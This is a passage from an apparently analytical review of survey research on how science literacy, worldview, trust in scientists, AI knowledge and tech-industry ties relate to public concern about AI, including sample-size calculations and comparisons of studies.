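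Similar sorting could produce a false sign of amplification. Democrats tend to work in occupations more exposed to AI. If this is especially true of Democrats with degrees, they might worry more than Republican graduates because AI can do more of their work. The party gap would then be wider among graduates for reasons unrelated to science literacy or group loyalty.

On one question, Bloom and Makridis found a party difference that education and occupation did not explain. Until the end of 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to think AI could displace them from their jobs, but by early 2026 a gap of 4.2 points had appeared. This suggests the parties' beliefs have begun to diverge for reasons other than the work their supporters do. It is not evidence of amplification, because it does not show whether the gap is larger among people with more schooling.

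Graduates also tend to follow politics more closely, so a gap that widened with education might only reflect that they know their party's position better. A science quiz would have the same problem, because people who know more science may also follow politics more closely. A survey that measured both science knowledge and attention to politics could begin to separate their effects.

An experiment on opinion polls shows how education can stand in for science literacy. In *Conditioning Public Opinion Perceptions by “Survey Methods 101”*, researchers tried to teach people to tell good polls from bad ones. The lesson made better-educated participants notably more critical of poor polls. But education no longer made a significant difference to the lesson's effect once the researchers accounted for science literacy and other individual differences. This was mainly due to science literacy. If the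 same is true of AI, comparing people by education would show any effect of science literacy only in a weaker and less precise form.

### A study that could settle the question

A decisive survey would give a large, representative sample of Americans the full worldview questionnaire, questions about party and ideology, and a science and numeracy test hard enough to separate the well informed from the very well informed. It would ask how likely AI is to cause severe harm and how serious that danger is, not whether people support AI or its regulation. It would offer "not sure" as an answer, and the researchers would decide beforehand how to treat that answer and how to judge whether AI is divisive.

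The same respondents should answer questions about climate change and about an issue that does not divide Americans culturally, such as artificial sweeteners. If literacy widened the gap over climate change but not over AI, a poor quiz or an unusual sample could not explain the result on AI. If literacy seemed to widen the gap over sweeteners too, something would be wrong with the method.

Education, occupation, use of AI or attention to politics, rather than science literacy, could strengthen the effect of worldview on concern about AI. Including these variables in the regression only as separate terms doesn't test this explanation. Researchers also have to add the product of each variable and worldview, then see whether the product of science literacy and worldview still predicts concern.

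All this requires a large sample, because the effect is probably small. In the 2010 climate survey, the interaction between literacy and hierarchy was 0.05 in size, with all variables measured in standard deviations. At that size, the gap between typical members of the opposing groups is 0.2 standard deviations wider among people one standard deviation above average in literacy than among people one standard deviation below.

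Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level. An estimate counts as significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. To pass that threshold 80 percent of the time, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. For a standardized interaction, the standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the sample size *n*. The effect of 0.05 must therefore equal 2.8 ÷ √*n*, which gives

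*n* = 2.8² ÷ 0.05² = 7.84 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 3,100

This calculation assumes that the sample is a simple random one, that literacy and worldview are nearly uncorrelated, that their product is unrelated to the other predictors, and that the regression explains almost none of the variation in concern. If the regression explained 30 percent of the variation, as it did for climate change, about 2,200 people would be enough. If weighting the sample to make it representative reduced its precision by a third, the requirement would rise from 3,100 to about 4,700.

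The figure of 0.05 also applies to science literacy measured with a good test. A cruder measure makes the interaction look smaller. If education had a correlation of 0.4 with science literacy and affected the divide only through that correlation, an interaction of 0.05 would shrink to 0.02, and detecting it would take about 19,600 people. This is a strong practical reason to include a science quiz rather than rely on education. Polls of ordinary size would therefore probably fail to show that education widens the divide, even if science literacy were widening it as much as it did for climate change.

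A sample the size of Wen and Chen's would have had about a one in five chance of detecting an interaction of 0.05, even with the right measures. The Wisconsin survey, with 2,519 respondents, was nearly large enough and lacked only the quiz and the worldview scales. With 3,100 people, a null result would also be informative, because an estimated interaction of zero would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.035 to 0.035, which would exclude an effect as large as the one for climate change.

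A survey of this kind could show whether amplification exists for AI, but not whether learning science causes it. To test that, researchers would have to teach science to a randomly chosen group. Duan, Ma'rof and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Engagement modes and attitude polarization toward AI*. In their study, 132 Chinese undergraduates spent six weeks learning about AI through structured courses, group discussions or their own research. Attitudes became less extreme among students who took the courses and more extreme among those who did their own research. This fits the idea that people's views diverge when they choose what to read.

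But Duan and colleagues define polarization as distance from a neutral attitude, not as a gap between groups. A class whose members all became strongly enthusiastic about AI would count as more polarized, even though they would agree more than before. The experiment also had only about 44 students in each condition, all from one university. A closer test of amplification would measure worldview first, teach general science rather than AI, and then compare the gap between cultural groups among people who took the course with the gap among people who did not.

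## Trust in scientists and worry about AI

Drummond and Fischhoff found that people who trust scientists are more likely to accept their warnings about climate change. Climate scientists did not create the danger they study, and nearly all of them agree that it is real.

Trust in science, meaning general confidence in science or scientists, could make some people more worried about AI and others less. AI researchers both build the technology and warn about it, so people who trust them might worry more because they believe the warnings, or less because they assume that capable people have the problem under control.

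Disagreement among experts further weakens the link between trust and worry. Suppose a listener applies Bayes' rule to the independent opinions of four experts. If the listener thinks each expert is right two-thirds of the time, each warning doubles the listener's estimated odds of serious danger and each reassurance halves them. At 80 percent, a warning quadruples the odds and a reassurance divides them by four.

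Four warnings would multiply the odds by 16 for the less trusting listener and by 256 for the more trusting one. Two warnings and two reassurances would leave both listeners' odds unchanged. So trust should predict who is worried when experts agree, as they do on climate change, but much less so when experts are divided.

### Four objects of trust

Surveys about trust in science can ask about several different things, and these need not relate to worry about AI in the same way.

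| Object of trust | What a trusting person believes | Expected link with worry about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Science as a force for good | Science solves more problems than it creates | Less worry |
| Scientists in general | Scientists are honest and know their subject | Unclear, because scientists disagree about AI |
| AI scientists | The people developing AI are able and responsible | Less worry |
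| Researchers who warn about AI | The warnings are sincere and well founded | More worry |

People can hold these beliefs in almost any combination. Someone who accepts Geoffrey Hinton's warning about AI has a reason to doubt that AI developers are acting responsibly, but may still trust doctors and physicists as much as anyone else does.

### Optimism about science

For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024. The respondents came from a commercial online panel and matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. On a scale from 1 (not at all concerned) to 7 (extremely concerned), they rated their concern about eight possible outcomes of AI, including a robot recommending cancer treatment, faked photos and audio in an election, scam phone calls and the loss of a satisfying job. The average rating was 4.45,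 and faked election material caused the most concern.

The researchers then ran regressions on about 1,190 of the respondents to see which characteristics predicted their answers. Each extra point of trust in science, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 0.17 points less concern and 0.22 points more support for developing AI. Between the lowest and highest levels of trust, the difference was about 1 point less concern and 1.3 points more support. Party had almost no predictive value. Compared with people who identified with neither party, Republicans were 0.03 points more concerned and Democrats 0.01 points less, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

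But the question behind these results was whether science "enables us to overcome almost any problem" or "creates unintended consequences and replaces older problems with new ones". Palm and colleagues describe this as trust in the effects of science on society, though "optimism" would be a plainer word. It does not measure whether people believe what scientists tell them. Someone who believed the leading researchers' warnings about AI would have to lean toward the second answer, since the warnings describe a grave new problem that science has created, and the survey would then count that person as distrusting science.

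The question also overlaps with the outcomes it is used to predict. A person who thinks new technologies generally bring new problems will probably think so about AI, whatever they think of scientists. And none of the eight concerns is about extinction or loss of control. Only one, that robots could become sentient or conscious, is close to what experts warn about.

Optimism about science goes with favorable views of AI in many other countries too. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted between December 2019 and March 2020. Among people who called AI either good or bad for society, 65 percent said good. That share ranged from 43 percent in France to 85 percent in India.

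Respondents also said whether the effect of science on society had been mostly negative, equally positive and negative, or mostly positive. Each step toward the positive answer multiplied the odds of calling AI good by 1.72. If a person who thought the effects of science were evenly balanced had a 50 percent chance of calling AI good, an otherwise similar person who thought them mostly positive would have a 63 percent chance. The relationship was statistically significant in 19 of the 20 economies. Each step multiplied the odds by 2.14 in the United States, 2.46 in Sweden and 1.21 in Malaysia.

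The survey included a question about trust in scientists, but Rice and Wu averaged the answers with those about the government, the military, the news media and business leaders. Each additional point on the combined four-point scale multiplied the odds by 1.66. Trust in business leaders had the strongest relationship with opinions of AI, and trust in the military had none, so the combined figure is a poor guide to the effect of trusting scientists. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the best-known warnings about extinction from AI.

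### More benefit, but not clearly less risk

The Wisconsin survey of October 2025 comes closer to measuring trust in scientists themselves. Eom and colleagues divided its respondents into three groups by how much "cultural authority" they granted science. Their scale combined trust in science as a source of knowledge, willingness to give scientists a role in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society.

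| Percentage who | Low authority | Moderate authority | High authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| See AI as very or extremely risky for society | 52.9 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| See AI as not risky or mostly not risky | 11.3 | 14.4 | 17.5 |
| See AI as very or extremely beneficial for society | 18.0 | 22.1 | 36.6 |
| Support research that involves AI | 50.2 | 58.6 | 74.9 |

The share expecting great benefit is twice as large in the high group as in the low group. The share perceiving high risk is lowest in the middle group, so it shows no such trend. Judging from the overall percentages, the three groups were about equal in size, so a difference of less than about 5 points between two of them could easily be due to chance. The 18.6-point difference in perceived benefit between the low and high groups is clearly real, but the 4.5-point difference in high perceived risk is doubtful.

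Nearly half of the people with the highest regard for science thought AI very risky, and three-quarters of them supported research on it. This group may include both people who trust AI's developers and people who believe warnings about AI, whose views may partly cancel out in the average. The scale used to measure regard for science cannot show this, because it combines optimism about science with deference to scientists.

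A survey in Japan and the United Kingdom also links trust in scientists more to hope about AI than to a lack of fear. In *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) report asking 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the UK in November 2024 to rate their trust in university scientists and in AI on seven-point scales. In Japan, each extra point of trust in scientists went with 0.29 points more trust in AI, compared with 0.14 points in the UK.

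Adding the statement "AI scares me" to the regression hardly changed these figures. The Japanese coefficient moved from 0.278 to 0.289 and the British one from 0.136 to 0.131, so trust in scientists does not seem to have worked by calming people's fears. Adding optimism about AI then lowered the coefficients to 0.252 and 0.097. This suggests that people who trusted scientists trusted AI partly because they expected more good from it, though most of the relationship remained after accounting for both fear and optimism.

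The same survey shows that a relationship among individuals may not hold between countries. British respondents trusted university scientists more than Japanese respondents did (4.76 versus 4.19), but they trusted AI much less (2.48 versus 3.41) and found it more frightening.

An older American survey found a similar pattern. For an earlier Wisconsin report, also called *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Calice, Bao and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,700 adults in February and March 2020 and asked which institutions they trusted to keep society's best interests in mind as AI developed. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust university scientists at least somewhat (79.4 percent versus 47.8 percent), but about equally likely to think AI at least somewhat risky for democratic society (75.0 percent versus 76.3 percent).

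Democrats and Republicans therefore differed by 32 points in trust but by only about 1 point in perceived risk. If trusting scientists made people 20 points less likely to see AI as risky, and the parties differed in no other relevant way, Democrats would have been about 6 points less likely than Republicans to see a risk (20 percent of 32). Some other difference between the parties could have hidden an effect of that size, but a very large effect would have been hard to hide. The parties differed more over benefits, which 71.3 percent of Democrats and 61.2 percent of Republicans expected.

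### What people think of AI scientists

Americans rate AI scientists less favorably than scientists in general. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues had people rate AI science, climate science and science in general on the same 13 statements, which covered credibility, prudence, bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. Respondents rated climate science in November 2023 and the other two in both February 2024 and February 2025. Each round had at least 1,500 respondents. The table gives some of the averages on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher is more favorable.

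| | AI, 2025 | Climate, 2023 | Science in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.50 | 3.87 |

Unintended consequences explain only part of the poor ratings, although Walter and colleagues consider them the main reason. AI scientists had their lowest score on unintended consequences, but they trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points, compared with 0.52). They trailed climate scientists by almost the same amount on unintended consequences, trustworthiness and shared values. The differences in competence were much smaller. People seem to think that AI scientists are competent but to doubt that they have the public's interests at heart.

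People could give AI scientists a low rating on unintended consequences because they accept, rather than reject, what some of those scientists say about danger. The researchers who signed the extinction statement would presumably agree that AI could have serious unintended consequences.

Ideology was much more weakly associated with these ratings than with ratings of climate scientists. In the next table, a positive coefficient means that liberals gave more favorable ratings or more support.

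| | Climate, 2023 | Science in general, 2025 | AI, 2024 | AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, in points | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Variation in ratings that ideology explains | 31% | 17% | 7% | 2% |
| Ideology coefficient for ratings, media use held constant | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Ideology coefficient for federal funding, ratings held constant | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

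Neither coefficient for AI in 2025 was distinguishable from zero. Similarly, Fox News use was associated with lower ratings of climate scientists (−0.13) and of scientists in general (−0.08), but had no clear association with ratings of AI scientists in 2025 (−0.02).

Liberals' greater trust in science carries over to AI only weakly. In 2025, liberals and conservatives both rated AI scientists lower than scientists in general, but the difference was 0.57 points larger among liberals, which left only a small ideological gap in ratings of AI scientists.

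These ratings predate the partisan gap of 2026. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter said that AI had not been politicized, "at least not yet".

The wording of the question may also matter. Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024), in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, asked 2,780 Americans to rate four occupations each, chosen at random from a list of 45 that did not include "AI scientist". On a seven-point scale, trust ranged from 3.71 for political scientists to 5.54 for marine biologists. It was 5.05 for computer scientists, 5.02 for data scientists and 5.04 for climatologists.

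Computer scientists tied with climatologists, although AI scientists were well behind climate scientists in the Annenberg data. The participants leaned slightly liberal, which should have helped the climatologists, so politics does not explain the tie. Perhaps people picture a university academic when they hear "computer scientist" and a technology company employee when they hear "AI scientist". A survey could test this by randomly assigning half of its respondents to each label.

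Gligorić and colleagues also found that trust in scientists correlated more strongly with their perceived morality (0.64) than with their perceived competence (0.53). Morality mattered most for scientists who work on contentious subjects, such as climatologists. If AI becomes more contentious, people's trust in AI researchers may depend more on what they think of the researchers' motives.

Trusting scientists is also different from wanting to follow their advice on policy. Participants imagined having to solve a serious national problem and divided 100 points of influence among seven parties, including citizens, politicians, their family and the scientist in question. Computer scientists received 25 points on average, climatologists 28 and data scientists 32. Across all occupations, trust correlated at only 0.33 with the influence people granted and explained about 11 percent of the variation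 in it.

### Does trust itself divide people?

Trust could polarize opinion on AI if liberals and conservatives drew different conclusions from it. The closest test is *In AI We Trust* (Yang and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed a nationally representative survey of US adults from early 2020, probably the same one that Calice and colleagues reported. People who had more trust in scientists and technology companies to handle AI responsibly were more supportive of AI, partly because of how they judged its risks and benefits.

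In Rice and Wu's summary of the results, liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did, trusted technology companies less, and supported AI more. The link between trust and support also differed significantly between the two groups. Yang and colleagues conclude that Americans had begun to see AI in political terms.

Like the interaction between literacy and worldview, the interaction that Yang and colleagues found between trust and ideology can mean either a wider or a narrower divide. The gap is wider among trusting people if trust goes with a larger rise in support among liberals, who were already more supportive, and narrower if the rise is larger among conservatives. The interaction is therefore evidence that ideology affects how people apply their trust to AI, but not by itself evidence that trust polarizes them. Yang and colleagues also measured support for AI, which can rise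 without any fall in worry.

Other American surveys differ on how well trust predicts opinions of AI. In one by Zhang and Dafoe, described in the review *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, university researchers were the most trusted group to develop AI, but trust in the various organizations did not predict support for developing AI in general. *Ingredients of “a confusing cocktail”* (Li, Zheng and Xu, 2025), a later survey of 981 US adults, found that trust predicted opinions of AI better than media use or knowledge did. The results may differ because opinions changed after Zhang and Dafoe's survey, or because the surveys asked about trust in different things.

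Trust in science did not divide liberals and conservatives in Drummond and Fischhoff's data from 2006 and 2010, but it has since become more political. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* tracks Americans' confidence in science from 1972 to 2022 and finds that it recently fell among conservatives and rose among liberals. This change was larger than any in the previous decades.

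In 2026, liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did and worried more about extinction from AI. People who trust scientists could therefore be more worried on average even if their trust had no effect on their worry. To test whether trust has an effect, researchers would have to compare people with the same ideology. How they ask about ideology also matters, because according to *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Americans who call themselves liberal trust scientists more, but those who place themselves on the left do not.

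After finding an ideological gap in trust for most of the 45 occupations, the same researchers ran a larger study of 7,800 Americans, *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025). Liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did in all 35 occupations it covered, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States*. The gap was widest in fields such as climatology and virology, but it also appeared for industrial chemists and petroleum geologists, whose work helps business.

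Even so, the most conservative participants gave scientists an average of 4.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.75 among the most liberal. Most conservatives therefore trust scientists enough not to dismiss a warning merely because a scientist gave it. Raising their trust seems difficult, though. The researchers tried five short messages on conservatives, and none had a significant effect. One message presented scientists as sharing conservative values, and another described the economic benefits of science.

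European evidence suggests how the two roles of AI scientists could divide people. *A four-level model of political polarization over science* uses data from ten countries to separate trust in particular fields from trust in science in general. With general trust held constant, people further to the right trusted environmental science and sociology less (coefficients of −0.10 and −0.11) and agricultural science and economics slightly more (0.08 and 0.09). They were thus relatively more favorable than people on the left to sciences that serve production, and less so to sciences that study its harmful effects.

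AI scientists both build a productive technology and criticize its dangers. If Americans' preferences resemble Europeans', conservatives should trust AI scientists more as builders, and liberals should trust them more as critics. The small ideological gap in trust in early 2025 could then reflect an average over both roles, and it might widen if the public came to associate AI scientists mainly with one of them.

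None of these surveys asked about trust in the researchers who warn about AI separately from trust in AI scientists in general. A question about "AI scientists" covers both Hinton and the engineers whose work worries him. Experiments that show people warnings from particular experts can separate trust in these two groups.

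## Technical knowledge and attachment to the technology industry

People who understand AI, use it or work for the companies that build it have some reasons to fear it less than others do and some to fear it more.

| | Why it might lower worry | Why it might raise worry |
|---|---|---|
| Tested AI literacy | AI seems less mysterious | People know how the systems fail |
| Self-rated knowledge | Confident people feel in control | People who follow alarming news feel well informed |
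| Use of AI tools | Everyday experience makes AI seem ordinary | Users notice its errors, or watch it do their own work |
| Technical training | People who fear AI avoid the field | People who fear AI join the field to make it safer |
| Trust in or work for technology companies | Income and loyalty favor the industry | Employees see dangerous results before the public does |

Both reasons given for technical training are forms of selection, in which the attitude leads to the training. A survey that finds less worry among trained people can't show whether they lost their fears by studying AI or had few to begin with.

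### Knowing more, fearing less and using less

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, which found that people who knew less about AI were usually more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite. The researchers had first asked 36 executives at a large European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

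In one of these studies, a thousand users of Prolific, a website for paid research participants, took a 17-question test of AI knowledge. They also rated their readiness to adopt AI, their fear of its impact on humanity and how magical it seemed to them. People with higher scores were slightly less ready to adopt AI but also less afraid of it. The reported test statistics imply that scores had correlations of about −0.07 with readiness and −0.11 with fear, so knowledge accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in fear.

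People who fear AI less can also be less willing to use it, because willingness depends on more than fear. Schwesig, Brich and colleagues found in *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?* that perceptions of both risk and opportunity predict willingness to use AI. Tully and colleagues emphasize a third influence, the sense that AI is magical. Someone who has no idea how a chatbot writes a poem may be awed by it and want to use it, while also finding it frightening.

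In their data, each additional correct answer went with a 0.13-point weaker sense of magic and 0.09 points less fear. Let *m* be how much each point of magic adds to willingness and *f* how much each point of fear takes away. Ignoring other influences,

change in willingness per correct answer = −0.13*m* + 0.09*f*

With the invented values *m* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.3, the result is −0.038, close to the −0.04 the researchers observed. Without the fear term, it would be −0.065. This is why the link between low literacy and willingness grew stronger when the researchers held fear and perceived capability constant.

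Another of the studies tested the magic explanation with 1,006 people. Some considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as feeling emotions, and others considered tasks that do not, such as calculation. For the first kind, people's preferences shifted 0.12 points away from AI and toward a human with each additional correct answer. For the second kind, they shifted 0.08 points toward AI, so knowledgeable people do not simply dislike AI.

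The link between literacy and actual use may be narrower than the paper's title suggests. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyzed the study in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tools over six months. For the four less common kinds, such as image generators and health apps, one standard deviation more literacy was associated with 32% lower odds of having used a tool. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds were 6% lower, a difference that was not distinguishable from zero. With Tully and colleagues' control variables, more literate people did use writing assistants less often, so the result for those tools depends on the method.

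Careless answers could explain part of this pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the quiz and will also have an 80 percent chance of reporting that they have used any given tool, because only one of the five possible answers is "never". Random answers would exaggerate the use of writing assistants, which about two-thirds of respondents reported using, much less than the use of the other tools, which only 22 to 35 percent reported using. An attention check at the start of the survey reduced this problem but may not have eliminated it.

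Self-rated knowledge can produce a different result. *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare* found that it had almost no relation to the obstacles health professionals saw to using AI. Interviews suggested that people with real technical knowledge had become more aware of error rates and legal liability, while others who claimed high knowledge had only a popular-science understanding. A question that groups these people together could easily show no effect, even if real knowledge makes people more critical.

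### Familiarity, and who becomes familiar

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, 2023) used surveys of representative samples of US adults from 2018 and 2020. People with more familiarity and expertise in AI were more likely to support self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery and autonomous cyber defense, but not autonomous weapons. Weapons were the least popular use. According to *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies*, support for autonomous weapons fell from 40.7 percent in 2018 to 31 percent in 2020.

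Familiarity with the task mattered as well as familiarity with AI. People who used ride-sharing apps, and so were used to letting someone else drive, were more positive about autonomous vehicles. But people were less supportive of AI that would take over tasks they already knew how to do. Similarly, Biały and colleagues write in their review that people tend to welcome AI that assists human judgment and distrust AI that replaces it.

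Support for a particular use of AI is weak evidence of how much people fear AI in general. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) measured that fear more directly in a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. Its measure of perceived risk averaged answers about whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations. People who more often encountered AI, or news and stories about it, saw slightly less risk (a correlation of −0.11). This measure of exposure combines using AI with hearing about it, and the two could have opposite effects.

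Exposure also depends on a person's education and job. That is why the 5-point gap between the parties in frequent AI use at work was no longer significant once Bloom and Makridis accounted for education. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in both parties 40 percent of graduates and 20 percent of other workers use AI frequently. If half of Democrats and a quarter of Republicans have degrees, then

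Democrats: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 30 percent

Republicans: 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 20 = 25 percent

The parties differ by 5 points even though party makes no difference to anyone's use of AI.

Knowledge could appear to affect worry in the same way. People who do well on an AI quiz probably have more schooling, and they may have more secure jobs or employers who encourage them to use AI. Any of these could make them less worried, whatever they know about how AI works.

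In their first study, Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries and found that people were less receptive to AI in countries with more AI talent, measured by an index of AI-related jobs, programming activity and coursework. When they accounted for each country's life expectancy, education and income, the coefficient for AI talent shrank by 40 percent, from −8.8 to −5.3. Part of the apparent effect of AI knowledge therefore reflected differences between richer and poorer countries.

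But controlling for more variables does not always improve the estimate. If learning about AI leads people to use it, and using it makes them less worried, then comparing only people with the same level of use misses part of the effect of learning. Controlling for education makes sense because education mostly comes before AI knowledge. AI use, however, can be a cause or a result of that knowledge, and a single survey can't show which.

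### What experts worry about

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI experts worry at least as much as the public about some things, which suggests that technical training does not simply make people calmer. In this Pew Research Center study, 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts answered many of the same questions between August and October 2024. The experts had written for or spoken at AI conferences, including conferences on policy and ethics.

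| Percentage who | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15 | 51 |
| Are extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25 | 56 |
| Are extremely or very concerned about less connection between people | 37 | 57 |
| Are extremely or very concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55 | 55 |
| Are extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |

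The experts were much less worried than the public about what AI might do to jobs and relationships, but about equally worried about its mistakes. One would expect this if they know how the systems fail. Their views on jobs also varied by occupation. Only 39 percent of experts, compared with 64 percent of the public, expected AI to reduce the number of jobs overall. Yet 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public, probably because the experts took self-driving trucks more seriously.

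Gender explains a small part of the gap in optimism between the experts and the public. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The overall figure of 56 percent implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50 percent, still far above the public's 17 percent. People who expect AI to turn out badly may also be less likely to make a career of it, which would make experts more optimistic as a group.

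The experts were optimistic about AI, but 56 percent worried more that the government would regulate it too little than too much, about the same share as among the public. The graduate students surveyed by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also combined enthusiasm for AI with support for regulation. None of the concerns in the table involves extinction or loss of control, so the comparison does not show how experts judge the dangers in the best-known warnings.

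The findings on knowledge seem to conflict mainly because researchers asked about different things. Tully and colleagues found that people with more AI literacy were less willing to use AI. In Horowitz's surveys, people with more familiarity and expertise supported it more, and 98 percent of the Pew experts had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Knowledge can have different effects on whether people use AI tools themselves, support self-driving cars or fear for humanity.

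The studies also cover different levels of knowledge. A 17-question quiz mostly distinguishes members of the public who know a little from those who know somewhat more, while the experts know far more than either. Chatbots might become less appealing to ordinary users who learn that they have no feelings, then more appealing again to people who learn to build them. This is a guess, because no study here covers the whole range with the same questions.

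### Trust in technology companies

Trust in AI companies is more strongly related to worry than knowledge or exposure is. In the 2023 survey by Bullock and colleagues, it correlated at −0.39 with perceived risk. This is partly because of how trust was measured. One measure was whether respondents believed that the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions, and answering no already implies a serious risk.

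People who trusted AI companies also tended to trust governments with AI (correlation of 0.68). Much of the apparent attachment to the industry may therefore be a general tendency to trust institutions.

In the same survey, one standard deviation more trust in AI companies went with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI development, with demographic characteristics and other kinds of trust held constant. Holding perceived risk constant as well reduced the figure to 0.14, so about half of the relationship overlapped with how dangerous people thought AI was. The rest may come from a belief that companies will take precautions without being forced to.

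A larger study seems to contradict this. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In one regression, high perceived risk, high AI knowledge and high trust in technology firms all had positive coefficients.

| Compared with people who are low on the same measure | Coefficient | Standard error |
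|---|---|---|
| High perceived risk | 0.634 | 0.074 |
| High AI knowledge | 0.257 | 0.047 |
| High trust in technology firms | 0.133 | 0.080 |

The regression's outcome was agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation", and worry was one of the predictors. These figures therefore don't show that either knowledge or trust in technology firms makes people more worried.

The knowledge result therefore means that, among people who see AI as equally risky, those who are more knowledgeable support regulating it somewhat more. The regression holds perceived risk constant, so it does not show whether knowledge makes people see more risk.

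The knowledge test also had only three questions. They asked people to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) as a feared consequence of AI. About 23 percent answered all three correctly and were counted as knowledgeable. The deepfake question partly tests whether people have heard about the dangers of AI, and hearing about those dangers might itself make them favor regulation.

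The result for trust is uncertain. The coefficient is 1.7 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Lundgren and Tallberg describe it as not significant, although their table marks it with a star. When they instead compared people who agreed that AI requires regulation with everyone else, the coefficient for trust was 2.3 standard errors from zero.

Even a real positive effect would not contradict the survey by Bullock and colleagues. Slowing AI down would clearly hurt AI companies, whereas they could help write regulations. Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between hypothetical regulations developed by governments or by technology firms. People with high trust in technology firms had a weaker preference for the governments' rules, though they still slightly preferred them. A person can therefore trust the industry, agree that AI requires regulation and want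 the industry to have a large role in regulating it.

### Is the technology industry a cultural group?

People have tech-industry affinity if they trust the technology industry, work in it, identify with it or believe that governments should leave it free to innovate. If this affinity works as a group identity, cultural cognition theory predicts that people who have it will play down the dangers of AI. If knowledge also amplifies the divide, the gap in views of AI risk between people inside and outside the group should be largest among the best informed.

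The Pew survey of experts is a partial test, because everyone in it knows a lot about AI. McClain and colleagues found that 60 percent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. The two groups' lack of confidence in government regulation differed by only 8 points (56 and 48 percent), so the experts at companies were not simply more trusting in general.

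Loyalty could explain the 21-point gap, but so could self-interest, since people at companies may earn more if the industry does well. They may also have seen safety work that outsiders have not, or researchers who distrust companies may have stayed at universities. The question was about how companies behave rather than how dangerous AI is, and an engineer could trust their own employer and still think AI might cause a disaster. If people in the industry defended it out of loyalty, it would be surprising for as many as 39 percent of its experts to doubt it.

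The industry's own warnings make it harder to treat the industry as a group with a single identity. Company heads signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and more than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. An AI researcher whose chief executive has publicly warned of extinction is in a very different position from the oil refinery worker in Kahan's example. But the signatures do not show what share of the industry agrees, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

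The technology industry may contain at least two camps, one that sees caution as part of building AI well and another that sees it as an obstacle. If so, the theory of cultural cognition predicts that each camp will credit the evidence that fits its view, dividing the industry over AI risk. A survey that averaged the two camps could miss this divide and find that people in the industry worry about as much as everyone else.

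High social status is also not consistently associated with support for the industry. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The high-status group had an 8.5 percentage point weaker preference for regulation that puts safety ahead of innovation, as one might expect of people who gain from new technology. But it had an 8.6 point stronger preference for rules made by governments over rules made by technology firms, which one would not expect from people loyal to the industry.

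To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask technology workers and the public the same questions about how likely AI is to cause severe harm. They would also have to measure how strongly respondents identify with the industry, separately from their employment and financial stakes in it. If identity matters, enthusiasts who neither work in technology nor own shares in it should also play down the danger. If self-interest matters, people with the most money at stake should worry least, whether or not they identify with the industry. If inside knowledge matters, people who work directly on advanced systems should differ from colleagues in sales or accounting with similar shareholdings.

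## Who is moved by expert warnings about AI

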